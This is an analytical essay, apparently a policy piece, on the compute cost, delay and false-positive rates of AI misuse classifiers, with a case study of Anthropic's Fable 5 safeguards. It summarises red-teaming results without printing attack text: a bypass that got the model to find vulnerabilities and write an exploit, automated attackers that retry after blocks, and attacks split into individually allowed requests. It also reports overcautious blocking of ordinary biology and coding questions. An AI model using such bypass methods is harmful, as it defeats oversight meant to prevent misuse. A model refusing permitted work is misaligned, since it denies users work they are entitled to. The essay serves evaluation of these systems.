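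The formula implies that the cascade uses 2.3 times less compute than running the second stage on everything. Cunningham and colleagues report that the system uses 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier it replaced, and that a more efficient second-stage classifier alone cuts compute threefold. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, which is smaller than the formula implies. Rounding could explain most of the gap, since a true factor of 2.5 for the new classifier would leave 2.2 for the cascade.

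The formula also assumes that escalated requests are average in length. If they are twice that length, the second term doubles. A tester should measure e as a share of tokens as well as a share of requests.

### Replacing the first stage with a probe

Because the first stage used most of the safeguard's compute, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which reuses activations the guarded model has already computed. In their example, which uses Google's open Gemma models, a probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

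With c₁ close to zero, the extra compute is almost entirely e × c₂. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic in the trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the system uses about 0.055 on the same scale, compared with 0.433 for the earlier cascade. This 7.9-fold reduction is close to the roughly eightfold reduction the paper reports, which is some evidence that the formula includes the main sources of extra compute.

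An offline test had suggested a larger compute saving. On a set of exchanges about weapons, a similar design used 100 times less compute than running the second-stage classifier on every exchange, which implies that it escalated about 1% of them. On real traffic, the escalation rate was 5.5% and the saving was 18-fold. Developers who quote a saving should therefore measure the escalation rate on the traffic the system will serve.

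### The claims of 40x and about 1%

Cunningham and colleagues compare their systems by setting the cost of the rebuilt 2025 design at 100.

| System | Relative cost of the safeguard |
|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 100 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 |

The paper's headline 40x reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, as the abstract states (150 / 3.5 is about 43). The exchange classifier was an intermediate design that used 50% more compute than the original 2025 system, because it scored outputs with a Haiku-sized model and the rebuilt original used a smaller one. Relative to the original design, the production system's reduction is about 29x.

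Anthropic announced that the new system adds roughly 1% to the cost of compute. Multiplying the two published figures, 3.5% and 23.7%, gives a similar result of 0.83%. However, the two percentages probably weren't calculated the same way. Under the 2025 method, outputs account for so little of the cost that the exchange classifier should have cost only about 3% more than the rebuilt design, not 50%. The 2026 figures must include something else, or come from traffic with much longer answers. The exchange classifier may, for example, process the cached prompt again each time it scores a new batch of the answer. At a tenth of the normal price, five such passes would add 50%.

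The percentage also depends on the price of the guarded model. Anthropic's 1% applies to traffic for Claude Opus 4, although the trial ran on Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4 costs five times as much per token as Sonnet 4, so the same classifiers add a much smaller percentage to it. If the 1% is right for Opus 4, they would add about 5% to a model at Sonnet's price on the same requests. Recalculating the 23.7% at Opus prices lowers it to 4.8%, and 3.5% of that is 0.17%. The claim of about 1% is therefore reliable only as a rough order of magnitude. Developers could avoid this problem by also publishing the safeguard's cost in cents per thousand requests.

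### How OpenAI and Google screen

Cunningham and colleagues note that the first tier of OpenAI's biology monitor checks whether a request is about biology, rather than looking for signs of an attack. If 6% of requests concern biology, the escalation rate e can't fall below 6% unless some of them skip the second check. This works for a subject few people ask about, but it would work badly for cyberattacks, because a filter for anything related to software would escalate a large share of ordinary programming requests.

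Google's published design targets cyberattack misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes experiments on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These experiments informed the probes that Google now runs in its products. The cascade in the paper uses two thresholds. It allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends only those in between to a language model for a second check. Anthropic's system, by contrast, checks every suspicious exchange a second time.

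The probe alone costs over 10,000 times less to run than a language-model monitor. Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error rate by sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. By the cascade formula, this costs about a twelfth as much as using Flash on every prompt. They also report a cascade that beats Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. That would mean sending only about 2% of prompts to Flash, so this cascade probably uses a different pair of thresholds. The error bars are wide, and both percentages come from test sets, so neither shows how much live traffic would be sent to Flash.

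### Delay

Two systems with the same compute overhead can make users wait very different amounts of time. Sharma and colleagues list delay, time to the first word, and smooth streaming as separate requirements, but the 23.7% figure doesn't measure any of them.

Suppose a model takes 800 milliseconds to produce its first word and the input classifier takes 300. The user waits 1,100 milliseconds if they run one after the other, but only 800 if they start together, because the classifier finishes first. The compute is the same in both cases. With a very long prompt, the classifier might take longer than the model and delay the first word even when they run side by side.

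Pauses can also occur later in the answer. An exchange classifier scores tokens in batches as the model writes them. If the system holds back each batch of 20 tokens until the classifier clears it, and the model writes 50 tokens a second, the words arrive in bursts at least 0.4 seconds apart. Showing the words immediately would avoid these pauses, but the user might read a few harmful lines before the system stops the answer.

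Escalation adds delay for only some users. If the second stage pauses an answer for two seconds and 5.5% of requests reach it, the average added delay is 0.11 seconds, but most people wait no longer than before. A virologist whose questions reach the second stage 60% of the time would wait the extra two seconds on most of them, even if every answer eventually arrived. Testers should therefore report the median delay and the delay for the slowest 5% of requests, both overall and for domain-adjacent users.

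Developers can sometimes use less compute if users wait longer. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) measured a small language model on an NVIDIA B300, a current data-centre chip. When 16 users shared the chip instead of one, the energy per token fell by 65%, but the time between a user's tokens rose from 2.15 to 6.35 milliseconds. Both researchers work for a company designing a rival chip, and they timed a model generating text, whereas classifiers mostly process input. Still, any developer who groups classifier requests to save money can make the same trade-off.

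### Costs outside the percentage

A block in the middle of an answer wastes the compute already used. At the 2025 averages, a model that stops halfway through its answer has already used 93% of the compute for the full request, because most of it goes to reading the prompt. The user may then try again. If every block leads to two more full requests, a flag rate of 0.05% adds 0.1% to total compute. A flag rate of 2% would add 4%, about five times what Anthropic's newer classifiers themselves seem to add. Customers who pay by the token may pay for some of this directly. In the saponin test, for example, the refused request cost two cents.

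People also have to review some of the flags. In the example of a million requests a day, the classifiers' 0.83% overhead comes to about $560 a day. If a reviewer who costs $60 an hour spends three minutes on each of the 500 flags, the reviews cost $1,500 a day, almost three times as much. Reviewing one flag in five would reduce this to $300.

Training and testing are mostly fixed costs, so they matter less as traffic grows. Sharma and colleagues paid $95,000 to the people who attacked their prototype. Spread over a year at a million requests a day, that is about 0.026 cents per request, roughly half the daily cost of the newer classifiers. At 100 million requests a day, it would be negligible. Kramár and colleagues found that training a probe on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones, so they designed probes that could be trained on short prompts and still work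 on long ones. A probe also depends on the internal activations of one model, so the developer has to train a new probe for each new model, whereas a separate classifier reads only text and can guard several models.

### Cheaper screening near the restricted domain

A screen that uses less compute can flag legitimate users in adjacent fields more or less often than the system it replaces. Anthropic's probe flagged benign science more often than its external classifiers did, but Google's probe flagged benign security questions less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

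| Monitor tested by Kramár and colleagues | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Benign security prompts flagged | Benign security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% |
| Simple linear probe with a moving average | 1.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% |

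The percentages are consistent with a test of 149 security prompts and 61 conversations, so small differences could easily be due to chance. The gap between 6.7% and 14.1% is barely large enough to rule that out. The gap between the two probes is much larger, although both take almost no compute to run. The selected probe may have done better than Flash because the researchers trained it on benign security prompts, whereas Flash had only written instructions.

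These results also show how a cascade could reduce the overall error while wrongly flagging more of defenders' prompts. Benign security prompts resemble attacks, so many of them probably fall between the two thresholds and go to Flash for a decision. If all benign security prompts went to Flash, their flag rate would rise from the probe's 6.7% to Flash's 14.1%.

The overall error score gives little weight to such a change. When Kramár and colleagues ranked their systems, they gave the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts 25 times the weight of the rate on benign security prompts. This is reasonable if security prompts are rare. Every blocked request counts equally if security prompts make up about 4% of benign traffic, but at 10%, a blocked security request counts only about a third as much as an ordinary one. According to their list of datasets, the researchers also left benign security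 prompts out of the data they used to set the threshold, so false alarms on those prompts did not affect it.

A developer can instead use some of the saved compute to improve accuracy. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, a second stage that uses four times as much compute would bring the total to 0.22 on the earlier scale, still about half that of the two-stage cascade. Larger classifiers are generally more accurate, so the developer could then raise the threshold and block fewer scientists.

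A rise or fall in the flag rate on near-domain prompts would barely change the average over all traffic, so a tester should run the old and new systems on the same set of these prompts and publish both flag rates alongside the compute saving.

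## Comparing two versions of a safeguard, with Claude Fable 5 as the case

An updated safeguard that a developer says blocks less can do so for three reasons. The classifier may have become more accurate, so it clears benign requests it used to flag. The developer may have narrowed the scope, so the rules now allow requests they used to forbid. Or detection may have weakened, for instance because the developer raised the threshold, so more harmful requests get through along with the benign ones. Legitimate users are blocked less often in all three cases, but only greater accuracy achieves this without giving up any protection.

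In the invented example below, a model receives 9,000 benign, 1,000 dual-use and 100 harmful biology requests a day.

| Version | Benign flagged | Dual-use flagged | Harmful flagged | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 900 (10%) | 900 (90%) | 98 (98%) | 1,898 |
| New, more accurate | 360 (4%) | 900 (90%) | 98 (98%) | 1,358 |
| New, narrower scope | 900 (10%) | 360 (36%) | 98 (98%) | 1,358 |
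| New, higher threshold | 540 (6%) | 730 (73%) | 88 (88%) | 1,358 |

The total falls by 28% in every case. The higher threshold lets 12 harmful requests through instead of two. But the ten lost detections make up less than 2% of the 540 flags that disappeared, so nobody would notice them in the total.

A real update can combine all three. Flags on live traffic can also fall because blocked users have stopped asking, even if the classifier hasn't changed.

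### Running both versions on frozen sets

To separate the three sources, a tester needs a benign set, a dual-use set and a harmful set, with prompts and labels fixed before either version runs. The tester then runs both versions on all three sets and publishes every flag rate. Greater accuracy lowers the benign rate and leaves the other two unchanged. A narrower scope mainly lowers the dual-use rate, and weaker detection lowers the harmful rate.

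The two versions need to be tested with the same context as well as the same prompts. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. The same question may therefore be flagged on one account but not on another. The tester should turn these sources off or give both versions identical copies.

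A new release often changes the model as well as the safeguard. If the new model writes longer answers, an output classifier has more text to flag. Users experience the combined result, so testers should report it. To isolate the effect of changing the safeguard, a developer can run the old and new text classifiers on the same stored exchanges. This doesn't work for probes, because a probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained on.

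Changing a safeguard's scope also changes the labels on the test prompts. Suppose the narrower rules in the example allow 600 of the 1,000 dual-use requests. The old version flagged 540 of those 600, and the new version flags none of them. Both versions made 900 mistaken blocks under the old rules. Under the new rules, the 540 flags also count as mistakes, so mistaken blocks fell from 1,440 to 900, or by 37.5%, although the classifier is no better at recognising benign requests. The tester should label every prompt under both sets of rules and report separately the prompts whose label changed.

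Using the same prompts for both versions also makes small losses of detection easier to see. Suppose the old version misses 20 of 1,000 harmful prompts and the new one misses 32. With a separate set of 1,000 prompts for each version, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.2 to 2.6 percentage points, which includes zero. If both were tested on the same prompts, and the new version missed 16 that the old one caught but caught four that the old one missed, the interval would run from 0.3 to 2.1 points.

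A test can't detect a loss of this kind if its harmful prompts are too easy. If both versions catch all 300 prompts in a set, either could still have a miss rate of up to about 1%. The true rate could have risen from 0.2% to 0.9% without the test showing it.

Even a difficult frozen test set doesn't measure how well a safeguard resists attack, because real attackers reword a request when a classifier blocks it. Evaluators should also test each version with fresh attacks from people or programs that can adapt, allowing the same time and number of attempts for both. They should report the results alongside the three flag rates.

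### The launch of Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. In the model's technical report, Anthropic explains that it prioritized the classifiers' robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and planned to improve their precision afterwards.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an informal test on the website seconds0, reports that the safeguards blocked exam questions on topics such as natural selection in giraffes, the energy released by electrons in a cell, and how long muscles take to recover after hard exercise. In Claude Code, the user saw an error message suggesting that the request violated Anthropic's usage policy. The tester warned that one such error could halt a larger job in which several agents work together.

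Much of the evidence of users' reactions is anecdotal. Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that the safeguards were overly broad. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* describes "a flood of false positives". The disease modeller Mike Famulare reported repeated fallbacks in Claude Code. These accounts show that legitimate users ran into blocks, but not how many did or how much work they lost, and people with a bad experience are more likely to write about it.

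Anthropic warns on its help page that users doing security work should expect high fallback rates, even though the model can help with routine tasks. The safeguards blocked none of the exam questions on computer security, so practical work probably causes most of the fallbacks. But the security researchers whose response had the greatest effect found that the safeguards let too much through.

### The bypass and the 99% claim

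Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the US government learned of the researchers' report, it imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day with a new cyber classifier. Anthropic states that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but the company doesn't say how many more.

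The 99% figure applies to one technique. A classifier trained to stop that technique might do no better against others, so the figure doesn't measure the share of all harmful requests that the safeguard catches. Anthropic reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. This outside evidence is useful, but without rates for each version, readers can't tell how much the update improved protection.

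Anthropic says the technique gave attackers little. Several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, including even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company therefore considers the bypass part of a borderline area that it blocks only as a safety margin.

If that is right, programmers accepted more false alarms in return for a small direct gain in security. They also got the model back, since Anthropic trained the classifier while working with the government to resolve the dispute. A full comparison would count both effects and treat the suspension separately, because a tester comparing June's traffic with July's could otherwise mistake a change in who was using the model for a change in the classifier.

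### Two versions of the 85% claim

On 6 August Anthropic moved its own apps and developer platform to a new biology classifier, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. During the rollout, different services could apply different classifiers to the same question, so anyone comparing results from that period needs to know which service each request used.

Anthropic says it rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier, rather than only changing the threshold. It announced on 7 August that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in its testing.

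On 1 September Anthropic described the result differently, saying that the new safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. That figure covers only one kind of mistake, while the August figure covers all biology fallbacks, including correct ones.

Both can be true, but only under certain conditions. Let e be the share of the original biology fallbacks that came from benign elementary or medical requests. If those fell by 85% and all others stayed level, the total would fall by

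0.85 × e,

which reaches 85% only if e is 100%. Rounding leaves some room. If the September figure was really 90% and the August one 80%, e would be 89%. So either roughly nine in ten of the original fallbacks came from elementary and medical questions, or fallbacks on other biology requests fell too.

The first explanation is plausible because the launch classifier blocked nearly all biology, and far more people ask about symptoms or homework than about protein design. The second would be more worrying because it would suggest a narrower scope or weaker detection. Anthropic says that dual-use requests still fall back, though its help page refers only to "a large fraction" of dual-use biology queries. The September wording may also just be a loose summary of the August result.

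We can't learn much about harmful requests from either version of the claim. If two of every 1,000 original fallbacks came from would-be attackers, the total would fall by about 85% whether the new classifier caught both or neither, because those two requests can change the result by at most 0.2 percentage points.

### Which of the three sources explains the fall

Retraining on more detailed examples probably made the biology classifier more accurate, but part of the update seems to be a change in what the classifier is meant to block. Anthropic intended to block almost all biology at launch, yet it calls the resulting blocks on harmless questions false positives. If the original constitution prohibited those questions, most of the blocks were correct under the rules at the time, and the rewritten constitution removed them by allowing the questions. If the original constitution already allowed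 the questions, the blocks were mistakes that Anthropic had chosen to tolerate. Testers could find out which is true by labelling a sample of the old flags under both constitutions.

The update may also have changed how well the classifier detects harmful requests. Anthropic's diagram illustrating the update shows the classifier's boundary moving towards dual-use content, leaving a smaller safety margin. A smaller margin should let more harmful requests through, unless the classifier's accuracy improved enough to compensate.

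The August announcement doesn't give the figures needed to check this. It reports only that the company verified the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. "Generally" could describe a classifier that misses one in 1,000 harmful requests or 50 in 1,000.

Outsiders could measure how often a later version blocks benign questions, because the seconds0 tester published the 120 questions and the code. At launch, the safeguards blocked 32 of the 45 questions in high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine. A fall of 85% would leave about five blocked. However, the set contains no harmful prompts, so even a result of zero wouldn't show whether the classifier had improved or stopped working.

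### The 60% claim and the new rule on vulnerabilities

Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, on 1 September. According to the announcement, the new model's cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, and Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Interventions include correct blocks as well as false positives, so the two figures would match only if correct blocks were rare or had fallen by a similar amount.

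Anthropic attributes part of the drop to a rule change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities. In July, Anthropic aimed to block searches for flaws that other widely available models couldn't easily find. According to the technical report on Fable 5.1, anyone may now use the model to search source code, but searches of compiled programs remain blocked because attackers without access to the source are more likely to need them. Labellers can apply the new rule more easily because they don't need to know what other models can find.

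The published figures don't show how much of the drop comes from this change. Let v be the share of earlier interventions that concerned newly allowed work, and g the fall in all other interventions. If the newly allowed work no longer triggers any, then

v + (1 − v) × g = 0.60.

| Share of earlier interventions that the new rule removes | Fall in the rest |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 33% |
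| 60% | 0% |

The last row is unlikely, because Anthropic also tested the safeguards on defensive coding, which the rules had always allowed. It sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions. Sampling from older models was sensible, because users of Fable 5 may already have learned which requests to avoid. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 did, though still more than Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Some of the 60% therefore comes from fewer blocks on benign work, but how much is unknown.

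The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. The announcement compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", while the technical report compares it with Fable 5 at launch. After launch, Anthropic introduced the classifier of 30 June, which flagged more routine coding. If that classifier had raised interventions from 100 to 125 in a given amount of work, a 60% cut would bring them down to 50, which is only 50% below the launch level. Part of the improvement would then reverse an increase that Anthropic had introduced two months earlier.

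### What the technical reports show about missed harm

The report on Fable 5.1 includes a cybersecurity evaluation that comes close to the test with three frozen sets. Anthropic measured the share of harmful examples that each model's own safeguards flagged, and Fable 5.1's safeguards flagged all of them. Fable 5 can't have done better, so the evaluation shows no loss of detection on that set, but it can't rule out a small loss on other examples.

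The vulnerability tests are more informative. They include searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which the safeguards should block, and in source code, which they should now allow. Sonnet 5's safeguards missed some of the compiled-program searches, which shows that the set can reveal weak detection. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of the legitimate source-code searches than Fable 5 did. However, Anthropic drew the examples from traffic flagged by its monitoring probes, and a language model graded them. The test therefore can't count searches that the probes missed.

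Anthropic also reran an automated attack on both versions. A language model without safety training tries to get help with tasks such as encrypting a victim's files or stealing data. It can send the guarded model up to 400 requests, see when the classifier blocks one, and return to an earlier point to try something else. A program checks whether each attack worked. Anthropic had changed some of the tasks since its previous report, so it retested the older models. Over eight runs per model, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

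Outside testers have also attacked both versions, and the September report describes their results for Fable 5.1. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It obtained useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones, but with only 100 harmful questions tested, the true success rate for them could still be about 3%.

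Another firm, Trajectory Labs, sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and never obtained a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers split an attack into small requests that the rules allow, such as explaining a type of flaw or writing a fix. In four of the ten, they obtained an exploit with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve similar results unaided.

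The classifier made no mistake in those sessions, because the rules allowed each request. A miss rate therefore can't measure the full risk of a narrower scope. When the rules allow more, letting some requests through no longer counts as a miss, even if those requests help an attacker just as much as before. To measure the effect of a scope change, testers also need to count completed attacks under the old and new rules.

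The June report states that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build exploits for flaws in a web browser component, after an average of 27 turns. The September report states that the newer classifiers consistently fired on its cyber tests, but it gives no matching count, so readers can't use this benchmark to compare the two versions.

There is no equivalent evidence for biology. The September report has sections on the coverage and robustness of the cyber safeguards, but none on those of the biology classifier. Its biology tests measure the model's capabilities rather than what the safeguard stops. The August claim of 85% therefore has no published miss rate from before or after the update, although a miss rate would matter most for that claim.

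The September report also gives over-refusal rates on sensitive but harmless prompts, which were 0% for Fable 5.1 and 0.01% for Fable 5. A reader could mistake these for the benign rate, but Anthropic ran the tests without its production classifiers, so they measure only trained refusals. Fable 5 could score almost perfectly on them in the same weeks that it turned away nearly every biology question.

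### Whether starting broad was justified

Anthropic's main defence of the broad launch is that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. The dates support this. The new biology classifier arrived 58 days after the launch, and the suspension took up 19 of those days, so people outside biology gained about five and a half weeks of use. Anthropic couldn't have foreseen the suspension when it chose to launch.

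The blogger thezvi makes a similar argument from the user's side in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He calls the safeguards overeager and wants the rate of fallback to the weaker Opus model to drop from about 5% to 1% and then 0.1%. But he argues that users who dislike these fallbacks would otherwise have had Opus all the time. This argument works well for the average user. A biologist sent to Opus on nearly every question gained almost nothing from the launch, though they also lost little because Opus remained available.

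Evidence also suggests that the danger went beyond textbook knowledge of weapons. Before the launch, Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and asked them to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Two of the three teams led by general microbiologists outperformed all three teams led by plant-disease specialists. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams finished in 16 hours. If the model can replace that much expertise, a safeguard that screens only for known weapons could miss a dangerous project made up of ordinary research steps.

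Critics can accept all of this and still object to how much the safeguard blocks. The crop exercise supports restricting advanced research, but not blocking questions about giraffes. Their strongest evidence is the seconds0 test, in which high-school biology fared no better than virology. Anthropic responds that it didn't yet have a classifier that could separate the two reliably enough.

Whether that answer holds depends on the unpublished miss rate. If the August classifier catches as many harmful requests as the original, the broad block only gained Anthropic time, to the detriment of students and patients. If it catches fewer, the broad block also provided extra protection, some of which Anthropic gave up in August. Running both classifiers on the same set of harmful biology prompts would show which is true, and Anthropic could publish both miss rates without revealing the prompts.

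### Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2

While Anthropic was loosening Fable's biology safeguards, it tightened those on its Opus line. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 doesn't switch to another model for biology questions, because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks. The newer Opus 5.5 is more capable, so it has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's and sends dual-use biology requests to Opus 5. This fits the experience of the two researchers whose saponin question Opus 5 answered and Opus 5.5 refused.

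How much a virologist loses depends on which model is the baseline and where they ask the question. In Anthropic's apps, the question still goes to Opus 5, the model that would have answered it before the upgrade, so the virologist keeps the old level of help but misses Opus 5.5's improvements. On the developer platform, the same question gets a refusal unless the customer has set up a fallback. A laboratory that changes only the model's name in its software could therefore start getting refusals to questions the old model answered.

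The change also makes averages across a company's models harder to interpret. Suppose Fable's biology flag rate falls from 10% to 6% while many researchers move from Opus 5, which has no biology fallback, to Opus 5.5, which has one. Total biology fallbacks could rise even though Anthropic has improved every classifier it had in June. Testers should report each model separately and follow the same users through an upgrade.

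The same help page says that, as of September 2026, biology is among the categories with Anthropic's lowest false-positive rates. It gives no numbers, and blocks on dual-use research probably don't count as false positives. Anthropic uses the low rate to justify charging for biology requests that it refuses before any output. The charge is partly meant to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive, but it also applies to legitimate users, such as a toxicologist whose question is refused.

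Anthropic later reported about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Combined with the August reduction, this suggests that about 9% of the original blocks remain, but the calculation is valid only if both figures measure the same kind of event on similar traffic.

Each further cut also deserves closer scrutiny than the last. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 biology fallbacks at launch came from harmless elementary questions and 50 from dual-use or harmful requests. Cutting the harmless fallbacks by 85% leaves about 142 of them, plus the other 50. If another 40% cut in the total also removes only harmless ones, about 65 of those remain, and the 50 dual-use or harmful requests make up 43% of all fallbacks. After that, Anthropic couldn't reduce the total by more than 57% without letting through some of the requests the safeguard exists to stop.
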